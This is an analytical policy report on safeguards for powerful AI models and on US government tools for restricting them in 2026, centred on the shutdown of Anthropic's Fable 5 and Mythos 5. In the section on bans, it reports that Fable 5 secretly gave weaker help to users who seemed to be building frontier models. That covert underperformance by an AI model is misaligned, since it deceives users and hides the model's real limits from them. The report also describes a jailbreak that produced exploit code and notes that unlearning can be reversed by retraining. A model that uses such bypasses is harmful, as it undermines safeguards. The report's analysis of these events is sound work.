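The most promising safeguard is to remove dangerous material from the data before training, so that the model never learns it and nobody can bring it back by stripping out refusals. Casper and colleagues describe several studies in which this greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats. One filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. According to Tse and colleagues, models trained on filtered data resist harmful retraining much better than models that developers fix afterwards, and do no worse on unrelated tasks.

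But OpenAI found a version of this filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, and Casper and colleagues suspect that results depend heavily on how the filtering is done. A filtered model can also still use dangerous information that somebody gives it or it finds with a search tool. Filtering seems to work best when a developer removes a whole field of science, and it does little to change general habits such as rudeness. It may help least against hacking, because programmers need the same knowledge as attackers to write secure software. Filtering therefore offers the most protection in biology, where defenders benefit least from a few months' warning.

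Tamper-resistant training aims to make removing a model's guardrails nearly as hard as training the model again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this promising but hard to do robustly, according to Tse and colleagues. A related technique, unlearning, is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but often seems only to hide it. Researchers have undone leading versions by retraining the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Casper and colleagues think that enough retraining can defeat any safeguard, so developers can at best make removal tedious and expensive. That would have to deter even the most capable attackers, since anyone who succeeds can share the altered model.

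Some companies offer guardrails that users can install themselves. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. It should help a business keep its chatbot within those rules, but an attacker will not install it.

Testing before release can at least show a developer what capabilities it is about to make public. Tse and colleagues recommend that testers retrain the model for misuse, as an attacker would, and then compare it with what is already available. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for this purpose and got the evidence while it could still change its decision. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the release, when the results could warn defenders but could no longer affect Z.ai's decision.

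Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In February 2026 Anthropic said that, after extensive testing, it still could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping a moderately resourced state programme to develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could keep monitoring that model after release, whereas a developer of an open model with the same doubts would have only one chance to decide whether to release it. Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and accepts that this would only work if China took part. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because they would endanger China too.

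Staged release gives the developer some time between the tests and the final decision. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes how Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. Z.ai then widened access through its own servers, and released the weights about two weeks after the launch. The delay let the partners report faults while Z.ai could still correct them, but it was far too short for defenders to repair much software. Anthropic's tests suggest that the safeguards were still easy to bypass when the delay ended.

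A developer could also stop before the last stage. *Beyond the Binary* recommends tiered release, and Tse and colleagues suggest letting only approved users download the weights of riskier models. Meta tried something similar with LLaMA in 2023, but somebody soon posted the files publicly. The developer could avoid that by keeping the model on its own servers and giving vetted users access, but those users would have to send it their data, which Hugging Face was glad not to do.

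## The legal tools that can halt or delay a frontier model

When the US government wanted to stop or delay the release of AI models in 2026, it had no law written for that purpose. Officials instead used powers that Congress had created to control exports and military purchasing. Where they had no suitable power, they asked companies to cooperate.

| Tool | Who uses it | Speed | What it reaches | How a company can resist | How it ends |
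|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | Commerce Department | Same day | Foreigners' access to a named model, including employees' | Lawsuit, on narrow grounds | Another letter, or a licence |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | Defense secretary | Same day, if urgent | Defence contracts | Lawsuit | Withdrawal or a court ruling |
| Executive order of June 2026 | National Security Agency and others | Up to 30 days' delay | Release of models that are very good at hacking | Decline to take part | A new order |
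| Informal request | Any official | As soon as the company agrees | Whatever the company agrees to | Refuse | Officials drop it |

### Export control by letter

The Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive technology mostly through published lists. It can also send one company a confidential "is-informed" letter saying that a named export now needs a licence, even if the lists don't require one. The company then has to stop that export until it gets the licence.

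On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

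The letter also applied inside the United States because the deemed-export rule treats giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. An Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco therefore lost access just as a customer in Delhi did. Permanent residents are exempt. Indirect use also counts, so Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to look for sales programs and coding tools that automatically send requests to a restricted model.

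The letter did not forbid training, but a similar one could slow it. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading, foreign employees who develop or maintain AI systems could need licences. A laboratory that relies on foreign engineers would struggle to train its next model without them.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

The letter's legality depends partly on whether using a model over the internet counts as receiving an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably doesn't. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, which Commerce has traditionally taken to mean handing over something like source code. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, architecture or code. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because such access reveals nothing.

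The department also issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that all three are still on the department's website. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give the department power over remote access. The bill's sponsors presumably doubt that the department already has that power.

Commerce could reply that access amounts to release because it makes distillation possible. But in a similar case, the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a single answer might be controlled technology if somebody needed it to make a controlled item. This would avoid the problem of release, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves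 and mentioned no particular answers.

Lutnick's stated grounds also fit the restriction poorly. He cited a rule against helping the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, but restricted foreigners of every nationality. He also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide restriction on those grounds. Commerce has a much stronger case for restricting employees who can access the weights, because the weights are the technology itself.

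Courts may take a long time to settle these questions. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing an agency, so challengers have to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, filed such a suit on 23 June.

Commerce can reverse a letter quickly. On 26 June, Lutnick let selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Both models were available again by 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

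### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A supply-chain-risk designation keeps a company's products out of certain defence contracts. The company can still train models and sell them to everyone else.

In autumn 2025, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He threatened that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

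The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records what happened after Anthropic refused. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump posted on social media, telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation in his own post and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Several agencies began cutting off Claude that day. The four-page memo justifying the designation is dated 2 March, three days after the posts.

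The posts went much further than the law. Hegseth relied partly on section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces, which covers only purchases for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or weapons. Before using it, he had to consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure would work, and notify Congress. Government lawyers later conceded that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Contractors could even use it to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

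Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had also invoked a second law, section 4713 of the procurement code, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review actions taken under it. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the section 3252 designation and the wider bans in under three weeks. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for criticising them, and that Anthropic could not alter or shut off a model once the Pentagon was running it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who wrote the memo had told Anthropic by email that they were "very close" to a deal. Under Lin's ruling, the Pentagon can still choose another supplier.

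Section 4713 lets officials shorten the usual procedures when national security is urgent. In April the appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic, letting the designation stand while it considered questions it called "novel and difficult", in an order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that the judges saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", which they weighed against the danger of managing the military's choice of AI during a war.

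On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation. Much depended on the word "manipulate" in the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took it to mean only skilful control, which doesn't require bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce terms that the Pentagon considers unreasonably restrictive would be a supply-chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic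 in the case, shares her worry. The worry is reasonable, since software licences commonly limit what customers may do.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November. Until the court acts, the section 4713 designation stands, while Lin's ruling blocks the one under section 3252.

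### The executive order and GPT-5.6

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary system for testing models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified procedure to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners". BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May had allowed 90 days, and that some industry officials wanted 14.

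The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that courts would quickly have blocked a mandatory system because the order cites no law that would support one.

The order doesn't define "trusted partner" or limit how long a model can be available only to trusted partners. Just Security points out that such a model might never reach the public. Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) asks what happens if the 30 days run out before testing is finished, or if officials and the developer disagree about the results. The developer can apparently release the model anyway, but it has to consider how officials might respond.

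McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the NSA, the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to set up the testing and design the voluntary framework. By then CISA had lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center. The Center for American Progress notes that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but chose not to publish it.

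Before the framework existed, OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 showed how the voluntary system might work. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days later. The order sets no limit on how long a broad launch can be delayed once partners have the model.

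OpenAI could legally have refused. But the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models two weeks earlier, so OpenAI's consent is weak evidence that the system is voluntary. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) argues that the delay showed the government was setting a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

### Requests without legal force

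Officials can also ask a laboratory to stop research, though none of the formal tools clearly lets them require it. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). Both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in encryption now in use. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, announced no pause, though the companies had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods.

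An order to stop publishing such research would face serious constitutional problems. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that courts presume a ban on publication to be unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. In the 1990s, a federal court in California agreed with an academic that export licensing of his encryption software restricted his freedom of speech. The Supreme Court never ruled on the case, so the question remains open. A request avoids these problems, but a company can't ask a court to overturn it, and refusing may be unwise if the company needs the same officials to approve its next model.

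### What Congress could add

None of these tools clearly allows the government to stop an American company from training a model with American staff. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, emergency economic sanctions would be an even weaker legal basis than export controls, partly because Congress has exempted "informational materials" from them. Mark and Scher conclude that an agency would need a new law before it could require approval for training or release. They think such a law could survive in court, since the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights. One example they draw on is nuclear power, where a company needs one permit to build a reactor and another licence to run it. Under a similar system, an AI company would need approval before training a model and again before releasing it.

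The most drastic bill now before Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. As the headline suggests, a list of precursor traits could cover models already on sale. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

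The Center for American Progress, which wants Congress to set rules for restricting models, calls the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act early attempts to address some of the problems.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The draft would require the government to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part. Anthropic has an interest in making its own products hard to ban, but after the events of June and the Pentagon dispute, it also has good reason to want a judge involved.

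### A necessary power or unchecked discretion?

Some of the administration's critics accept that the government needs a way to act fast. Millions of people can use a hosted model on the day it launches, but an agency can take months or years to write a rule. The Brennan Center wants officials to keep enough leverage to slow or halt releases while defenders prepare. The Center for American Progress thinks the June letter may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. On this view, Commerce used the only fast tool it had, then loosened the restrictions as it worked out who could safely have access.

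Critics argue that officials can now reward and punish companies without explaining why. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving only one party's national committee early access to a model before an election, or delaying one laboratory's model while a competitor releases its own. Just Security adds that large laboratories may like this system because they help write its rules, while smaller companies have to court officials to become trusted partners. In Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complains that the government cut off foreign access to America's best models "arbitrarily and abruptly", undermining its own programme to promote AI exports.

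There is some evidence for both views. A jailbreak of a model that can find and exploit software flaws is a plausible emergency, and the restrictions ended within three weeks. But Anthropic said on the day of the letter that it had received no detailed written support for the government's concerns. Lin found that the Pentagon's stated reasons for its designation were a pretext, though the appeals court rejected the claim of retaliation. The administration's allies deny that the Pentagon dispute influenced Commerce. Outsiders can't check this, because Commerce never had to publish its evidence.

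### Limits on emergency powers and their cost in speed

The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps an override by Congress. Most of these limits would not delay an initial order to restrict a model.

A time limit on an order has no drawback until the order expires. If Congress had capped the June letter at 14 days, the letter would have expired on 26 June, the day Commerce first relaxed it. Some dangers could outlast the limit, and a developer might wait for the order to expire instead of fixing the fault. Officials could renew the order, but they would have to produce new evidence each time, which would take staff away from the problem itself.

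Officials should have their evidence before they act, so disclosing it to the developer need not take more than a few hours, and it could speed up the repair. Telling the public is riskier, because a description of a jailbreak could help people use it. Officials could publish their reasons after the developer has fixed the flaw.

Publishing the framework would take almost no time. Companies would know in advance which abilities worry the government, although some might train their models to score just below the threshold. Writing a formal rule would take much longer, and Mark and Scher doubt that ordinary rulemaking can keep up with AI. Mayer Brown suggests a quicker option, in which Commerce would put models above a published technical threshold in a temporary category of its export list, so every developer would face the same rule.

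Letting Congress override an order would not slow the government down, but it might not restrain it much either, because the president could veto the override and Congress would then need two-thirds of both houses to lift the order. Making the order lapse unless Congress approved it would be a stronger check, but an order issued in a real emergency could then expire because Congress was too busy or divided to vote.

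Court review before an order takes effect, as in Anthropic's draft, would cause the longest delay. A judge on call might decide within hours, but a contested hearing could take days or weeks, while anyone with access to the model kept using it. Review afterwards avoids that delay but can come too late to help the company. Commerce's restrictions on Anthropic lasted only 19 days. Lin blocked the Pentagon's measures in less than three weeks, but the appeals court took 200 days to rule, even on an expedited schedule.

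Congress could instead let an order take effect immediately but lapse after a week unless a judge confirmed it, so the company would know when it would get a hearing. The judge would need a security clearance and independent technical advice. Even then, many judges would probably defer to officials on national security, as the majority in Washington did.

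## What an abrupt restriction does to a laboratory

The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 was the first time the US government had forced a frontier model off the market. It lasted less than three weeks, so it is a fairly good guide to the effects of short restrictions. No comparable restriction has lasted a year or more, and most claims about the effects of one are guesswork based on the laboratories' accounts and contracts.

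### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same model with different guardrails. Fable 5 had the strongest guardrails the company had ever used and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of organisations could use it, for defensive security work. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and nobody had objected.

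Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past Fable 5's guardrails. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that he mentioned the finding and that officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

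The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened on 12 June. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor and that other companies' models could do the same things.

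Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday. During the G7 summit in France on 16 and 17 June, the administration demanded nearly unbreakable guardrails and a full account of who had access to Mythos, according to FutureSearch's *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended* (2026). Security experts consider unbreakable guardrails impossible. By 18 June, officials had accepted this and were working with Anthropic on a severity scale for jailbreaks. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown took part in the talks while Amodei mostly stayed out, and people close to the discussions told Bloomberg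 that this had reduced friction.

On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline until Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and it went back on sale worldwide the next day.

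To get there, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company promised to let the government test its most powerful models and their guardrails before release, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also agreed to work on a voluntary industry-wide standard. None of this guarantees that the government won't impose restrictions again. In the 26 June letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

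### Why the government acted

FutureSearch considers four possible explanations for the restriction: officials panicked over something harmless, the model was dangerous, officials worried about foreigners getting access to it, or the administration wanted leverage over a company it disliked.

Officials were relying on more than Amazon's report when they issued the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. Taken alone, Amazon's finding looks harmless, and the timing of the order, only about a day after Jassy's call, suggests panic. When Anthropic tried the same task on eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, all of them could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender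 would ask.

The NSA may have had good reason to worry. Senator Mark Warner said the agency's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified test systems within hours. Nobody has verified this, and FutureSearch notes that the Economist editor who passed it on warned against taking it literally. Fable 5 had the same model behind its guardrails, so if the account is even roughly right, officials could reasonably have feared that somebody would find a much worse jailbreak than Amazon's. But restricting foreigners would have been a strange remedy, because an American with such a jailbreak could do just as much damage.

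A rule about nationality makes more sense if officials were worried about who already had access. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China, and Anthropic cut it off when the government asked. Some news reports named the company as SK Telecom, which denied any link with China. But the administration refused to exempt even America's closest allies, and foreign and American customers eventually regained access to Fable 5 on the same day.

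The order may have been meant as leverage against Anthropic, which was already suing the administration over the Pentagon's designation and had just filed confidentially to sell shares. When Amodei objected that the order would keep the model off the market, Lutnick reportedly replied, "that's the point". On 23 June, FutureSearch still considered politics the most likely explanation, at just over 50%, partly because the government had restricted only Anthropic. But a feud with Anthropic would not easily explain why, three days later, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI's chief executive had sat beside President Trump at the summit.

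Officials seem to have had a different worry about each model, judging by how the order ended. They allowed only organisations they had approved to use Mythos 5, which has few guardrails, and they let everyone use Fable 5 once Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak. Bad relations with Anthropic probably made them quicker to act and slower to believe its assurances, but the terms they accepted were mostly about security.

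A laboratory that wants to avoid a similar order would like to know which of the government's concerns mattered most. More testing before launch might prevent a false alarm, and identity checks would help if the concern was foreign users, but neither would do much if the government wanted leverage.

### What the shutdown cost Anthropic

Anthropic kept selling Claude Opus 4.8 and its other models throughout, so its customers had alternatives. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* puts the company's annualised revenue in May at $47 billion, or about $129 million a day. At that rate, 19 days without any sales would have cost about $2.4 billion. The real loss must have been much smaller, since Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and had hardly begun to earn anything.

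Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by July, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second. That growth was slow for Anthropic, but Mowshowitz mostly attributes it to better competition, some unpopular Opus models and a rule that lets Anthropic keep Fable users' data for 30 days to look for jailbreaks.

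Some customers thought the model was worse when it returned. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that it refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks. Requests that trigger the new filter go to Opus 4.8. Defenders had also lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, just when they were supposed to be using their head start over attackers.

Investors did not seem to mind the shutdown much in the end. Anthropic's May funding round had valued it at $965 billion. When its shares began trading on 19 November, their price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion. The few weeks off the market did not ruin the company, though it might have been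 worth even more without them.

### Lost sales

A long restriction costs more per month than a short one, because the models the laboratory can still sell fall further behind. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Two weeks later Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on most of Moonshot's published benchmarks. If the order had lasted all summer and Commerce had also blocked any successor, a cheaper rival could have matched the best model Anthropic was allowed to sell.

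Suppose a restriction costs a laboratory $1 billion in the first month, and that the monthly loss grows by $0.2 billion each month as rivals improve. Over a year, in billions of dollars, it loses

12 × 1 + 0.2 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 11) = 25.2

A restriction twelve times as long therefore costs about 25 times as much.

Some customers also never come back. A business that loses a model for three weeks can use another one in the meantime, but after a year it will have rebuilt its software around a competitor's. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by mid-June, less than four months after the dispute became public, the Pentagon had already moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that the government could restrict its models again, according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer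 relationships* (Business Standard, 2026). Cautious customers may keep a second supplier for that reason.

If an order lasted long enough, a laboratory could build nationality checks and resume serving Americans. But Greenberg Traurig warns that customers with foreign employees would need their own controls. Many large companies might then decide that an unrestricted model was less trouble.

### Staff who are foreign nationals

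Many of Anthropic's employees were born abroad and need its models for their work. Under the June order, those who were neither citizens nor permanent residents lost the right to use the newest models until 26 June. Working with Opus 4.8 for two weeks was probably an annoyance for most of them. Losing access would have been worse for anyone whose job was to study or improve Mythos 5, including the people who test it for faults.

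In a year-long restriction, a laboratory would have to split its teams by nationality or apply for licences for its foreign staff. Engineers barred from the most interesting work would start looking for other jobs, and the laboratory would find it harder to recruit from abroad. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on the first day of the shutdown, the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories would return to China. Few people would move to another country over a two-week dispute, but some might after a year with no sign of the restriction ending.

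### Investors and compute contracts

The June order came when Anthropic was about to sell shares. Semafor wrote that a company will struggle to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion while one of its key products is off the market. FutureSearch expected any delay to come more from paperwork than from a lack of buyers. Anthropic would have had to explain the order in its prospectus, and extra questions from regulators could have pushed the sale into 2027. The need to settle before the sale presumably strengthened the government's bargaining position.

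Olek Skwarczek, an analyst at Multiples.vc, told Oninvest that the order would matter little if the government reversed it, but that permanent oversight from Washington would be a serious risk. The price investors paid in November suggests he was right that a reversed order would matter little. Investors may also have decided that some oversight was tolerable, since every leading American laboratory faced it by then.

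In a long halt, the compute contracts would matter most. Anthropic has committed to spending about $800 billion on compute. If we assume the payments are spread evenly over ten years, it would owe $80 billion a year. The $131 billion it had on hand in October and the $81.3 billion from the share sale would cover about two and a half years of payments without any revenue. A one-year halt therefore probably wouldn't bankrupt Anthropic, but it would use up much of the money meant for growth, and investors would be reluctant to provide more. A laboratory with less cash might have to renegotiate its contracts within months.

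A laboratory that is the only one restricted can probably rent its spare chips to competitors. But if the government restricts all laboratories, few companies will want the chips, and cloud providers and chipmakers will share the losses.

### Release dates

A laboratory has only a few months to sell a model before a better one arrives. If it has four months, a 12-day wait like the one for GPT-5.6 takes up a tenth of that time, and a 30-day wait takes up a quarter. A laboratory could avoid some of the loss by starting government tests earlier, and would lose less if its rivals had to wait too.

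Other companies may also become more cautious about launching. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model because a similar order could cost it billions in revenue. He expected Anthropic and the government to settle their dispute within 48 hours and then have another in six weeks. The dispute over Fable 5 lasted much longer than that and hasn't recurred, but one unexpected order is enough to make a company allow extra time in its launch schedule in case of another.

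A laboratory that had to hold back a model for a year would probably skip it and launch whatever it had built since, losing the whole return on the older model. Anthropic, for example, announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had a successor ready by June.

### Bans on release and bans on training

Commerce restricted who could use two finished models but left Anthropic free to train new ones. Even if the government had banned all new releases, Anthropic could still have improved its models and used them to write code and do research. It evidently thinks its models are useful for this. At launch, Fable 5 secretly gave less effective help to anyone who seemed to be building a frontier language model, until complaints led Anthropic to make the restriction visible, as Willison describes.

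A ban on release therefore widens the gap between the best model and the best one the public can use. If a laboratory builds a better model every four months and can release nothing for a year, the public ends up three models behind. Customers can't prepare for abilities they have never seen, and outside researchers can't look for faults in a model they can't use. A gap can also open without a ban, as it did with Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, but companies usually want to release their models because they need the money. The gap also couldn't keep growing indefinitely under a ban, because investors would eventually stop funding models that nobody could buy.

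Under a ban on training, a laboratory could keep selling its existing models, and its business might even improve at first. Anthropic, for example, spends most of its computing budget on research and future models. It would still have to pay for the chips it had contracted for, but it could use them to serve more customers. The ban would hurt a laboratory later, once competitors outside the ban had overtaken it and its best researchers had grown bored.

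Models could still become more useful under a training ban. Engineers could give an existing model better tools or more time to work on each problem, and they might argue that the ban did not cover small rounds of further training. Whoever wrote the ban would have to decide which changes to a model count as training and which count as ordinary maintenance.

### Does a pause store up compute?

Opponents of a pause in training often argue that it would end in a dangerous jump in abilities. During the pause, companies would keep building data centres and researchers would keep finding better methods through small experiments. When it ended, a laboratory could use all the new chips and methods in one enormous training run. Abilities that would otherwise have come in several steps would then come all at once, leaving less time to find problems.

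Strictly speaking, nobody can store compute, because an hour of chip time that goes unused is gone for good. What builds up is the number of chips and the stock of methods. To see how fast, suppose that the computing power available for the largest training run triples every year, and that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, as they did between 2012 and 2023. After a pause of *t* years, the first training run would be more powerful than the last one before the pause by a factor of

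3^*t* × 2^(1.5*t*)

| Length of pause | Chips and methods improve as fast as before | Chips and methods improve half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 1 year | 8.5 times | 2.9 times |
| 2 years | 72 times | 8.5 times |

A halt as short as the one in June would lead to almost no jump afterward, even if it stopped all training. A pause of a year or two could end in a large jump, but it would probably be smaller than the middle column suggests. Companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train with them, and researchers often need large experiments to find out which methods work. Engineers would probably also hesitate to attempt a training run eight times as large as any they had done, because a mistake at that size would be very expensive.

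Even in the middle column, the jump only takes the laboratory to where it would have been without a pause. In the right-hand column, the laboratory is still well behind that point. The pause delays the more powerful model in both cases, so the question is whether the extra time is worth the model's more sudden arrival, which depends on what people do with that time. A government could also lift its limit in stages, so that laboratories had to test a model of intermediate size before training a bigger one.

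The argument is most convincing for a pause with a known end date a year or two away. Companies would have strong reason to keep building data centres so that they were ready when it ended. If nobody knew when or whether the pause would end, they would be more likely to cancel their orders.

Under a ban on release, a laboratory keeps training models, so its own progress remains gradual. But when the ban ends, customers and attackers could get a year's worth of progress in a single day.

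### Who gains from a restriction?

An order against one laboratory most obviously benefits its domestic competitors. Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told Roytburg that Amazon was behind in the race to build frontier models, so it did not suffer much if the leader had a setback. But Amazon also owns part of Anthropic and stood to lose if the share sale went badly. OpenAI had less competition in the market for the newest models for two weeks, and then the government delayed OpenAI's own launch. There is little sign that Anthropic's customers left quickly, since it still received most of the spending on Vercel's marketplace in July. A year-long restriction would have given competitors far more time to win them over.

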